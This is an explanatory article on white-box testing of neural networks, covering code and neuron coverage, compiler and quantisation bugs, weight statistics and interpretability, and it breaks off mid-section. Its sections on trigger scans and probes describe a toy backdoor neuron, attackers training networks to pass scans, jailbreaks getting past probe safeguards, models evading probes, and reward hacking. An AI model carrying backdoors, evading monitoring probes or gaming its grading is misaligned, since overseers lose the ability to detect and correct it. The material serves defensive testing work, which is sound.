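# White-box testing of neural networks: weights, activations, paths and coverage

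## The parts of a network and the idea of test coverage

White-box testing, also called structural testing, uses knowledge of a system's internals to choose tests or to measure how thorough a set of tests is. In ordinary software the internals are lines of code, but most of a neural network's behaviour depends on numbers learned in training. A tester with access to the network can read those numbers and see how the network uses them to process each input. Researchers have therefore tried to apply the software engineering idea of coverage to neural networks. Coverage is the percentage of a system's internal parts that a set of tests has exercised.

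### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network processes a list of numbers in layers. The input layer holds the original numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The output layer gives the answer, for example a score for how likely the photograph is to show a cat. The hidden layers between them consist of neurons, small units of arithmetic that each produce one number.

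A neuron works in two steps. It multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, which belongs to that one connection, and adds up the products together with a bias, a constant of its own. Then it applies an activation function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation value, which goes on to the next layer. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, write u for the sum and v for the activation value. For a neuron with two inputs v1 and v2, weights w1 and w2 and bias b, that gives:

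- u = b + w1·v1 + w2·v2
- v = ReLU(u), which is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is one of several activation functions and the easiest to follow by hand. For example, a neuron might have two weights, both equal to 1, and a bias of -0.5. Inputs of 0.7 and 0.6 give a sum of 0.8, which ReLU leaves unchanged as the activation value. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 give -0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. A neuron is active when its activation value is above some threshold. With a threshold of zero, this neuron is active in the first case and inactive in the second. The activation pattern of an input consists of a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one.

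A real network gets its weights and biases from training rather than from a programmer. They usually start as small random values, according to the *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB). A training program runs examples with known answers through the network, compares each output with the right answer, and uses the error to adjust the weights and biases slightly. It repeats this, often over many passes through the same data, until the outputs are good enough.

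The usual methods of software testing fit neural networks badly. When a programmer gets a rule wrong, the mistake is in a line of code that a colleague can read, but a network's mistake may be in its weights even when the code around them is flawless. Sun and colleagues point out that control flow, the order in which a program executes its statements, does not capture what a network learned in training. There are also many numbers to inspect, since the most capable AI models contain hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (mostly weights), according to *AI Integrity* (2026).

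### Test suites, oracles and access

A test suite is the set of inputs on which a tester runs the network. An oracle is whatever determines whether each output is right, such as a written specification, a second program or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the need for an oracle as a bottleneck, because without an automatic one a human has to judge every output.

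AI systems make this worse. ISTQB lists several reasons, including vague requirements and tasks too complex for people to check the answers. Its remedies include agreed tolerances (a self-driving car must stop within a maximum distance) and metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. No remedy covers everything. Measuring coverage needs no oracle, so it takes little effort, but for the same reason a coverage figure alone cannot show that even one output was right.

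Adversarial examples are one kind of failure for which an oracle takes almost no extra work. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. If the original photograph showed a cat and no person can see the change, the right answer is still "cat", so nobody needs to label the new picture. Sun and colleagues count adversarial examples as the "bugs" in their experiments and rank them among the most prominent safety concerns about neural networks.

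Testers also differ in how much of the system they can see. Electropedia's *black-box testing* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, describes a tester who chooses inputs using only the functional specification, which describes what the system should do. Electropedia defines white-box testing as testing in which the tester chooses inputs using knowledge of the system's internal structure.

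Whether a tester has white-box or black-box access to an AI model often depends on who holds the weights. Most outside evaluators today have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which means they send in inputs and read the outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines white-box access as also including the activations and gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as some other number in the calculation changes. A tester can use it to work out which way to change an input to make the network fail. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) names this search for adversarial inputs as a common use of white-box methods.

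White-box access creates a security risk, since someone who sees activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can lower that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or by inviting evaluators on site. Anyone can inspect a model with downloadable weights, but *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) says such networks are so complicated that what one finds inside is hard to use.

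If a programmer forgot a requirement altogether, no line of code corresponds to it, so white-box tests derived from the code will miss it. For this reason, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) avoid the term "white-box testing" in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide to testing aircraft software. They describe writing the tests from the requirements first, then looking at the code to see what those tests left out. They insist that coverage is "a measure, not a method or a test". The advice also applies to neural networks, and people who generate inputs purely to raise a coverage figure go against it.

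### Coverage of an ordinary program

Hayhurst and colleagues illustrate the weakest kind of coverage with a fragment of two lines:

```
if x > 1 and y = 0 then z := z / x
if z = 2 or y > 1 then z := z + 1
```

Each line contains a decision, which is everything between "if" and "then". Each decision has two conditions, the simple comparisons joined by "and" or "or". Suppose a programmer typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line. The table shows the final value of z in the correct program and the mistyped one for each of six tests.

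| Test | x, y, z | First decision | Second decision | Correct result | Result with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 4 | true | true | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1, 1, 4 | false | false | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2, 0, 6 | true | false | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1, 2, 4 | false | true | 5 | 5 |
| E | 1, 0, 4 | false | false | 4 | 4 |
| F | 2, 2, 4 | false | true | 5 | 3 |

(The two decision columns are for the correct program.)

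Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. Test A executes all of them, so a suite with only test A scores 100% without exposing the mistake.

Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. Tests A and B together give full branch coverage, because each of the two decisions comes out true at least once and false at least once, but they still don't reveal the mistake.

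Path coverage counts whole routes through the program. Two decisions with two outcomes each make four paths, and tests A to D take all four. They still miss a confusion of "and" and "or" in the first line, because its conditions are either both true or both false in every test, and "and" and "or" then give the same answer. Path coverage can also require many tests, since each further decision in a row can double the number of paths and a loop can make it infinite.

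Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires every decision to take both outcomes and every condition to take both values. The tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own. Tests A, E and F meet these requirements. In the first line, only x > 1 changes between A and E, and only y = 0 changes between A and F. Each change turns the decision from true to false. The same three tests also happen to meet the requirements for the second line. Test F exposes the mistake because the result is 3 instead of 5. The three tests therefore find a mistake that four tests with full path coverage missed, even though none of the three takes the route of test C.

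For a decision with n separate conditions, MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination of true and false takes 2 to the power n. Hayhurst and colleagues cite aircraft code in which single expressions had 36 conditions or more. For 36 conditions, MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Testing every combination would take about 69 billion, which would run for almost 22 years at 100 tests a second. DO-178B, the guidance aviation regulators relied on at the time, therefore required MC/DC for the most critical software rather than every combination.

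MC/DC can also miss simple mistakes. Another of the NASA examples is a program that should switch an output on when altitude is greater than 2,500. This is a single condition, so two tests are enough for full MC/DC, say at altitudes of 25 and 32,000. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed 5,000 or 20,000 instead of 2,500. To check the threshold, a tester needs altitudes of 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501. These values come from the requirement, and none of the four coverage criteria (statement, branch, path or MC/DC) calls for them.

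A coverage figure is mostly useful for finding what nobody has tested. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, point out that coverage guarantees only that a test executed a line, not that the test checked the result properly. A low figure is much more informative, because it means that large parts of the product have had no automated testing. Google's guidelines call 60% acceptable, 75% commendable and 90% exemplary, but the three engineers care more about someone looking at the uncovered lines and deciding whether the risk is tolerable. Fowler (2012), in *Test Coverage*, calls coverage "of little use as a numeric statement of how good your tests are". Fowler would be suspicious of a figure of 100%, which suggests that people wrote tests to raise the figure. In the extreme case, those tests execute every line but have no oracle, so they check nothing.

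### The comparator network

A network of four neurons is small enough to follow all of this by hand. The comparator network takes two readings, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and should raise an alarm exactly when x1 exceeds x2. It has had no training; these formulas fix its weights and biases:

- First layer: a1 = ReLU(x1 - x2) and a2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 0.5)
- Second layer: b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2 - 0.25) and b2 = ReLU(a2 - a1)
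- Output: y = b1 - b2, with an alarm if y is above 0

The oracle is trivial, since anyone can see which of two numbers is larger. Here are four tests, with the activation pattern in the order a1, a2, b1, b2.

| Test | x1, x2 | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | y | Alarm? | Correct? | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | yes | yes | 1110 |
| T2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | -0.25 | no | yes | 0111 |
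| T3 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | 0000 |
| T4 | 0.45, 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | yes | yes | 1010 |

All four tests pass, and they look like a decent suite. Every neuron is active in at least one test, which meets the simplest coverage criterion for networks, full neuron coverage. Every neuron is also inactive in at least one test.

With x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.6, the first layer gives a1 = 0.1 and a2 = 0.8. The second gives b1 = 0.1 + 0.8 - 0.25 = 0.65 and b2 = 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7. The output is y = -0.05, so the network gives no signal even though x1 is the larger reading. All four neurons are active at once, which did not happen in any of the four tests.

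The cause is the bias of b1, which is -0.25 and should be 0. Whenever b1 and b2 are both active, a2 cancels out of the subtraction and leaves y = 2·a1 plus the bias of b1. With a bias of 0, y is positive exactly when x1 exceeds x2. With a bias of -0.25, y is positive only when x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.125. If the two readings add up to 0.5 or less, a2 is zero and x1 must exceed x2 by more than 0.25. The network never raises a false alarm, and it misses real ones only when the readings are fairly close together.

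As in the altitude mistake, a comparison point is in the wrong place and the tests are too far from it to reveal the error. The fault also produces adversarial examples. At (0.75, 0.6), the output is 0.05 and the alarm correctly sounds. If x1 drops by 0.05, the alarm stops, even though x1 is still the larger reading.

With a real network, a tester starts with the program code, moves on to the weights, connections and activations, and then measures which neurons and which paths between layers the tests have reached. The tester next generates inputs to fill the gaps, checks whether the larger suite finds faults, and adapts the measures to the transformer networks behind language models. Finally, the tester estimates how often the network will fail under its operational profile, the mix of inputs it will receive in use, and reports the results as safety evidence.

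## Testing the program code that runs the network

The program that runs a trained network is ordinary software. It prepares the input, does the arithmetic layer by layer and turns the result into an answer. A tester can measure its statement and branch coverage with the usual tools. Coverage reaches 100% almost immediately and has hardly anything to do with what the network learned. It is still worth measuring because this code has many bugs of its own.

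### Full coverage from a single test

Here is the comparator network as a program, with one ReLU routine that all four neurons share:

```
def relu(u):
    if u > 0:
        return u
    return 0

def alarm(x1, x2):
    a1 = relu(x1 - x2)
    a2 = relu(x1 + x2 - 0.5)
    b1 = relu(a1 + a2 - 0.25)
    b2 = relu(a2 - a1)
    return b1 - b2 > 0
```

Test T1, with inputs 1 and 0, calls the routine four times. The sums are 1, 0.5, 1.25 and -0.5, so the check "u > 0" is true three times and false once. This one test runs every statement and takes both branches of the only "if" in the program.

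A programmer could instead write a separate "if" for each neuron, which gives eight outcomes to cover. T1 covers four by making a1, a2 and b1 active and leaving b2 inactive. T2 adds an inactive a1 and an active b2, for a total of six. T3 leaves every neuron inactive, which covers the last two. Each decision has only one condition, so these three tests also achieve full MC/DC.

Either way, all three tests pass, and the alarm still fails to sound at (0.7, 0.6). Correcting the bias of b1 from -0.25 to 0 would not change any branch outcome in the three tests, so the faulty network and the correct one get identical coverage. In a real system, the bias would be one of millions of numbers stored in a file separate from the code, and the program would loop over the layers, running the same few lines whatever the input and weights.

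*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced neuron coverage, compared it with code coverage on 15 networks for tasks such as reading digits, steering a car and detecting malware. Ten random inputs gave 100% code coverage on all 15, and for most of the networks a single input was enough. With the activation threshold set at 0.75, the same ten inputs activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is the better measure of thoroughness, but the comparison only establishes that full neuron coverage is harder to reach.

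Aerospace engineers take the same view of code coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that one test case can give 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), think the usual coverage targets are achievable for a network but don't represent its behaviour.

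Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, explain what is lost. When programmers derive tests from requirements, a gap in coverage is a clue. If every test passes but some code never ran, then the requirements are incomplete, the program does something nobody asked for, or there are too few tests. With a network, the code coverage report has no gap to investigate. Ashmore and Banks list four conditions that make coverage work for ordinary software and argue that networks meet none of them:

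| Ordinary software | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| The requirements are complete. | Networks solve open-ended problems, for which no complete and verifiable set of requirements exists. |
| Requirements break down into smaller ones. | Some breakdown may be possible, but not to a level that a programmer could code directly. |
| Behaviour is closely linked to code structure. | The link between neuron activations and behaviour is indirect and poorly understood. |
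| Coverage is efficient to measure. | Highly optimised hardware may not give access to individual activations. |

The comparator network is an exception to the first and last rows. Its requirement fits in one sentence, and anyone can read its four activation values. The weak link between structure and behaviour is still enough by itself to make code coverage miss the fault.

### Bugs in libraries and compilers

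Bugs in the code that runs a network can spoil its output even when the weights are good. In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users noticeably worse output. Anthropic blamed infrastructure bugs alone, according to InfoQ (2025). A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some output for several days. Another bug was a compiler error in the step that selects the highest-scoring candidates for the next piece of text. The bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints hard to interpret. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on September 17.

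Tests often miss bugs in this kind of software. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Foundation Cracks*, examined 230 bug fixes in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for working with language models. The library's tests had caught only 14 of the bugs when programmers introduced them. (The true catch rate is probably higher, since a bug that the tests stop before release may never need a separate fix.) For 139 bugs, Jiang and colleagues ran the test suite again to find out why it had missed them:

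- For about 32%, no test called the function that contained the bug.
- For about 42%, tests called the function but did not take the branch or path with the bug.
- For about 26%, tests executed every buggy line and failed to notice the wrong result.

Checking coverage carefully could therefore have drawn attention to the code behind roughly three-quarters of these bugs. In one case, the tests only ran a model with its caching option switched off, and the bugs were in the code that runs when it is on. Catching the remaining quarter would have required a better test oracle.

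Testers can detect a crash without knowing the correct output, but many bugs don't cause crashes. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in five programs that run language models. More than 35% had symptoms other than crashes, such as wrong output, unusual slowness or a system that stopped responding. Testers rarely have an exact expected answer for generated text, so Liu and colleagues suggest checking for garbled characters, incoherent or inconsistent answers, abnormal lengths and repeated passages.

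A deep-learning compiler translates a model into faster code for a particular chip. To test the compiler, a tester can use the uncompiled model's results as a more convenient oracle. For example, PyTorch, a popular framework for building networks, can run the same model with or without its compiler, torch.compile, and the tester can compare the results. This method is called differential testing.

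In *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 123 bugs in the part of torch.compile that reads a Python program and records its calculations. Of these, 88 caused crashes, 28 inconsistent results and 7 timeouts. The researchers then gave GPT-5 descriptions of the bugs' causes, and it wrote new tests to run with and without the compiler. The tests exposed 23 previously unknown bugs, 15 of which PyTorch's developers have confirmed.

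Bugs that give wrong results without any warning are the more worrying kind. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 116 of them in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*. Of these, 44 were in the translation of individual operators (such as matrix multiplication), 39 were in memory handling, 23 were in the capture or reuse of the model's calculations, and 10 were of other kinds. One compiler bug of this type prevented the language model OLMo from training properly.

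Li and colleagues also tried five existing tools that generate compiler tests. Together the tools found 26 of 77 known bugs. The bugs they missed included 13 in single operators, even though at least one tool had tested every operator concerned. The tests lacked the particular inputs that trigger the bugs, such as extreme numbers or parameters at a boundary. The altitude tests in the NASA guide had the same gap.

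Some bugs also appear only after several runs. The compiler stores its translated code and reuses it for later calls, sometimes when it should not. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model should return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 over six calls, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, so the first error came on the fifth call. The problem may extend beyond PyTorch, since *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) began with 135 candidate reports of such bugs from PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow and MindSpore.

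### Conversion and quantisation

Developers often train a network on powerful servers and then convert it to run on a phone or an aircraft computer. Conversion frequently includes quantisation, which stores numbers less precisely, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This saves memory and time, but the converted network is not exactly the one the developers tested. Sometimes it fails completely, although smaller changes are easier to overlook. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) audits public model registries for quantised language models that do not work.

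In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a model that judges the sentiment of sentences, then compared the converted models' answers with the originals' on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit precision reproduced every answer. Some 8-bit conversions were plainly broken. One changed 98% of a classifier's answers, which any accuracy test would catch.

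One 8-bit version of ResNet 50, a widely used image classifier, lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy but changed 4.07% of the answers. It corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, which nearly cancelled out, so an accuracy test would not reveal the changes. In the other changed cases, one wrong answer replaced another. The converter also uses a small sample of inputs to set the scale of its integers. Two versions built from different samples disagreed on 3.44% of the images, so testing one build does not show how the next will answer.

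Where accuracy held up, most of the answers that changed were ones for which the original's top two probabilities were close. For one photograph, the original gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and a converted version put the spaniel first. So before converting anything, Rane set aside the 200 inputs for which the original's top two answers were closest. At least one answer in this set changed in each of the 46 converted versions that altered 0.5% or more of the answers in the full test. None changed in the 35 versions that altered no answers in the full test. With a random set of 200 inputs, no answers changed in four of the 46 versions. Rane ran the phone software on desktop-type processors, so results on actual phones may differ.

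The same thing can happen to the comparator network. Suppose a chip can store biases only as multiples of 0.3, so -0.25 becomes -0.3 and -0.5 becomes -0.6. The outputs then change as follows:

| Input | Original y | Converted y | Difference | Original alarm | Converted alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: (1, 0) | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.15 | yes | yes |
| T2: (0, 1) | -0.25 | -0.30 | 0.05 | no | no |
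| T3: (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| T4: (0.45, 0) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| (0.74, 0.6) | 0.03 | -0.02 | 0.05 | yes | no |

Only the last input stops triggering an alarm, although its output changes by just 0.05. The output for T1 changes by three times as much without affecting the decision. With a tolerance of 0.1, a tester would reject the harmless change and accept the harmful one. Tests therefore need to compare decisions as well as numbers, and to include some inputs whose outputs are close to the decision threshold.

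### A procedure for testing the code

These results suggest covering the code first and then checking that the deployed model matches the trained one:

1. Measure statement and branch coverage of the preprocessing, any custom operators, the conversion scripts and the post-processing. Investigate whatever the tests have not run, and give every test an expected result.
2. Test operators with empty inputs, extreme values and unusual parameters. Call the compiled model repeatedly with changing inputs and internal state.
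3. Run the trained model twice on the same inputs. If the results differ, find out why before using them as a reference.
4. Feed identical preprocessed numbers to the trained and deployed models, then repeat the comparison from the raw inputs. If only the second comparison fails, suspect the preprocessing.
5. Compare every output number within a tolerance chosen in advance. If one falls outside it, compare the activation values layer by layer to find where the difference starts.
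6. Count the changed decisions, both on ordinary test inputs and on those the trained model barely decides. Set the acceptable number in advance too.
7. Do all this on the hardware the system will use, and repeat steps 3 to 6 after any change to the compiler, converter or hardware.

Post-processing needs particular care after quantisation. One of Rane's converters returns 8-bit codes that the calling program must rescale. A program that treats them as ordinary decimals gets the wrong numbers even if the network ran correctly.

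For the tolerance in step 5, a common rule is |d - t| ≤ A + R·|t|, where t is a number from the trained model and d is the matching number from the deployed one. A is a fixed allowance, which matters most when t is near zero, and R·|t| is an allowance proportional to the size of t. For example, with A = 0.001 and R = 0.01, the deployed model's output may differ from a trained model's output of 2 by up to 0.021.

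Demanding exact equality would produce false alarms, because different processors and libraries round differently. The largest difference in any output score among Rane's strict 32-bit conversions was 0.0045, and it changed no answers. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) describes a search for crashes and for differences between results on ordinary processors and graphics chips, which found 26 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow. PyTorch's developers rejected one other kind of report, about a difference they considered normal rounding. Quantised models need a wider tolerance, so the number of changed decisions matters more for them.

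The reference can also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, often uses the output of Transformers as the right answer in its tests, so the tests can miss a mistake that both share. An exact copy of the comparator network would pass every comparison with the original but still miss the alarm at (0.7, 0.6), because both would have the same wrong bias.

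## Inspecting weights, connections and activations

A tester who knows what the comparator network is for can find its fault from the formulas, without running any tests. The alarm should sound as soon as x1 exceeds x2, but the bias of -0.25 in b1 prevents this.

This works because a person designed the network and gave each neuron a job. In a trained network, nobody specifies what each weight should be, and there is no single right value because countless sets of weights and biases produce the same behaviour. For example, multiplying the weights and bias that feed a2 by 10 and dividing the weights that leave it by 10 does not change the output for any input. Neither does swapping a1 and a2 along with their connections. A wrong answer may also result from thousands of weights that all look ordinary.

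For this reason, testers usually begin inspecting a trained network by looking for features that would be defects in almost any network. They can then compare its weights with those of other networks, or try to work out what its neurons have learned to detect.

### Mechanical checks

| Symptom | Measurement | Usual causes |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid numbers (infinity or "not a number") | Count them in the weights, activations and gradients | Overflow, division by zero |
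| Dead ReLU neurons | Share of neurons that output 0 on all the training data | Training steps that are too large, a very negative bias |
| Saturated sigmoid neurons | Share of neurons whose outputs stay near the ends of their range | Unscaled inputs, large starting weights |
| Exploding weights or gradients | Largest values in each layer during training | Training steps that are too large, poor starting weights |
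| Vanishing weights or gradients | Typical size of the values in each layer | Saturated neurons, small starting weights, many layers |
| Redundant connections | Change in the outputs after removing the connection | A network larger than the task needs |
| Layers wired wrongly | Sizes and order of the layers, and the functions between them | Programming mistakes |

*TFCheck* (2019), which presents a library for finding training problems, calls a ReLU neuron dead if it always outputs zero. Training cannot easily revive such a neuron, because the gradient for its weights is zero whenever it is inactive. It is hard to establish from data that a neuron is always inactive. On tests T2 and T3 alone, a1 would look dead even though it works. Sometimes a tester can find out for certain by calculating the largest sum a neuron could receive. For example, a neuron that adds x1 and x2 with a bias of -2.5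 can never be active, because neither reading exceeds 1 and the sum is therefore at most -0.5. The usual remedy is to take smaller training steps. If that fails, *TFCheck* recommends a variant such as leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative sums.

The sigmoid is an older activation function that maps any sum u into the range from 0 to 1, using v = 1/(1 + e^-u). Its slope falls from 0.25 at u = 0 to about 0.007 at u = 5, where the output is about 0.993, so training hardly changes the weights there. *DeepDiagnosis* (2021) puts the sigmoid's saturation points at sums of -5 and 5. The method in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) instead uses the outputs to give each neuron a score that approaches 1 as the neuron saturates. It counts a neuron as saturated at about 0.95 and warns the developer when more than half of a layer is saturated.

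Small slopes have a larger effect in deep networks because the training program calculates an early layer's gradient by multiplying together the rates of change in all the later layers. Ten factors of 0.25 multiply to about one millionth, so the early layers barely learn. If each factor is 3 instead, the product is 59,049, and a single training step can change the weights far too much.

A weight near zero is only weak evidence that a connection is redundant. Rescaling a2 as described above shrinks its outgoing weights by a factor of 10 without making them less important. The tester has to remove the connection and see whether the outputs change. This check would miss another kind of redundancy in the comparator network. Since a1 is positive exactly when x1 exceeds x2, it could control the alarm by itself. The other three neurons only add a mistake, so removing them would change the outputs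 by correcting it.

Training monitors run many of these checks automatically, so that developers don't spend days training a network that has stopped learning. AutoTrainer, one of the tools in *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023), also attempts repairs. It takes a trained model and its settings, resumes training and records the accuracy, the error and the gradients. Its rules detect vanishing and exploding gradients, dead ReLU neurons, slow learning and an error that swings up and down. It then tries standard remedies, such as capping the gradients or replacing the activation function. If none works, it reports the failure.

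Automatic architecture checkers work before training starts. They read the program's definition of the network and compare the number of values each layer produces with the number the next layer expects. They also apply rules of good design, for example that an activation function should separate two layers of weighted sums. Breaking this rule does not cause a crash. If a programmer forgot all four ReLU functions in the comparator network, it would collapse into the single formula y = 2·(x1 - x2) - 0.25, and tests T1 to T4 would still pass. (The broken version would even miss fewer alarms than the original.)

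The comparator network as it stands would pass nearly any such check, because its numbers are valid, its layers fit together and every neuron is active for some input.

### Statistics of the weights

Developers often release a model's weights without its training data, so researchers have looked for signs of quality in the weights alone. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) is an early attempt. The usual method, spectral analysis, treats a layer's weights as a matrix W, with one row per neuron and one column per input, and computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.

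If the weights are random, nearly all the eigenvalues of a large layer fall within a predictable range. Training tends to push some of them far above it. In many trained networks, large eigenvalues become rarer roughly according to a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues near λ is proportional to λ^(-α). The exponent α is the tail index. With α = 2, doubling λ makes eigenvalues a quarter as common, and with α = 4 a sixteenth, so a lower α means a heavier tail of large values. Researchers can estimate it from the n eigenvalues above a cutoff λmin:

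α = 1 + n / (sum of ln(λ/λmin) over those n eigenvalues)

Martin and Mahoney proposed the tail index α as a measure of a network's quality and built a tool called WeightWatcher to compute it, according to *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026). In that paper's tests, the α of one narrow layer gave near-perfect predictions (R² of 0.984, where 1 is perfect) when the share of wrong labels in the training data varied, but the predictions failed when the training settings varied instead. A tester who doesn't know how two models differ in training therefore can't safely rank them by α.

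It is also doubtful that most layers follow a power law. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) applied statistical tests to fully connected layers from several networks, including the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19. Only one of these layers, the third in AlexNet, passed. In the others, the data either contradicted a power law or better fit one that falls off faster at the end. A fitted α can still be a useful summary of such a layer, even though it is not the exponent of a true power law.

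In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) look for a theoretical reason for the pattern. They use marginal likelihood, which measures how well a model accounts for data, averaged over its possible parameters. Marginal likelihood predicted quality across large image networks and language models, and they derive a formula that connects it to heavy-tailed spectra.

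Spectral analysis cannot find the comparator's fault, because the fault is in a bias and the weight matrices contain no biases. Both layers have eigenvalues of 2 and 2, and correcting the bias would not change them. Multiplying the weights feeding a1 by 10 and dividing those leaving it by 10 would change the first layer's eigenvalues to 200 and 2 without changing any output. Even a perfect prediction of accuracy would be one number for the whole network, and the tester still wouldn't know which inputs fail.

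### Scans for hidden triggers

An attacker who tampers with the training data can make a network behave normally except when an input contains a particular pattern, such as a small sticker in a photograph. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the pattern. We can illustrate this by adding a fifth neuron to the comparator network, t = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1.99), and adding 200·t to the output. When both readings are 1, the output rises from -0.25 to 1.75 and sets off a false alarm. If the readings were random, t would be active for only about one input in 20,000.

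On ordinary data, t looks like a dead neuron. One defence is therefore to remove neurons that clean inputs never activate, but this may also remove some that the network needs for rare but legitimate inputs. The weight of 200 is easy to spot here, though an attacker could spread the effect over many neurons.

Other scans try to reconstruct the trigger. For every possible answer, the scanner uses gradients to find the smallest change that pushes most inputs towards that answer. An answer that needs a far smaller change than the rest may have a trigger. A tester with the training data can also group the examples that share a label by their activations. Poisoned examples often form a separate group, because the network classifies them by the trigger rather than by the usual features.

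These scans work best when the network chooses from a short list of answers and the trigger is simple. In a language model, the trigger could be a phrase, a date or a topic, and the range of harmful outputs is practically unlimited. An attacker who knows which scan to expect can also train the network to pass it, so a clean result is fairly weak evidence that the network has no backdoor.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

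Researchers try to find out what a network has learned by linking its activations to ideas that people understand. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from inputs with and without some property. Many probes compute a weighted sum, s = w·h + c, where h is the list of activations and w and c come from training. The probe classifies an input as having the property when s is above a threshold. Running it takes little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway.

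A probe for "x1 exceeds x2" in the comparator network could read a1 alone and be right every time. At (0.7, 0.6), a1 is 0.1, so the probe gives the right answer, but the alarm fails to sound. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the later layers may use it badly or not at all.

AI companies already use probes to catch misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares two such systems. Anthropic's probes read every layer, assess the request and the reply together, and screen for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's read one middle layer, assess only the request, and screen for cyberattacks. Known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) still succeed more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried. Neither system addresses the risk that a model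 might learn to evade the probe during training.

Researchers can also use probes to look for misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by gaming the grading instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking is accompanied by a clear internal signal, which the probes can detect in real time.

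A probe can only find what a researcher thought to look for. Examining neurons one at a time avoids this problem, but many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the features that are mixed together in a network's activations. An encoder turns the activations h into a longer list of numbers f1, f2 and so on, most of which are zero for any one input. A decoder then rebuilds h as approximately f1·d1 + f2·d2 + ..., where each d is a learned direction, a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons. Training reduces the difference between h and the rebuilt version while keeping most of the numbers at zero. Researchers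 then look at the inputs for which each number is highest and try to name the feature, for example "recipes with chocolate".

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after later improvements in architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it is right, testers could learn more from the original neurons than many researchers assume.

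### Translating activations into text

Ordinary probes return a number or a single word. *LatentQA* introduced a language model that answers open-ended questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on more varied tasks. These oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on tests that involve looking for hidden behaviour in a model. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), their training questions have known answers, such as what a hidden instruction to the model contained.

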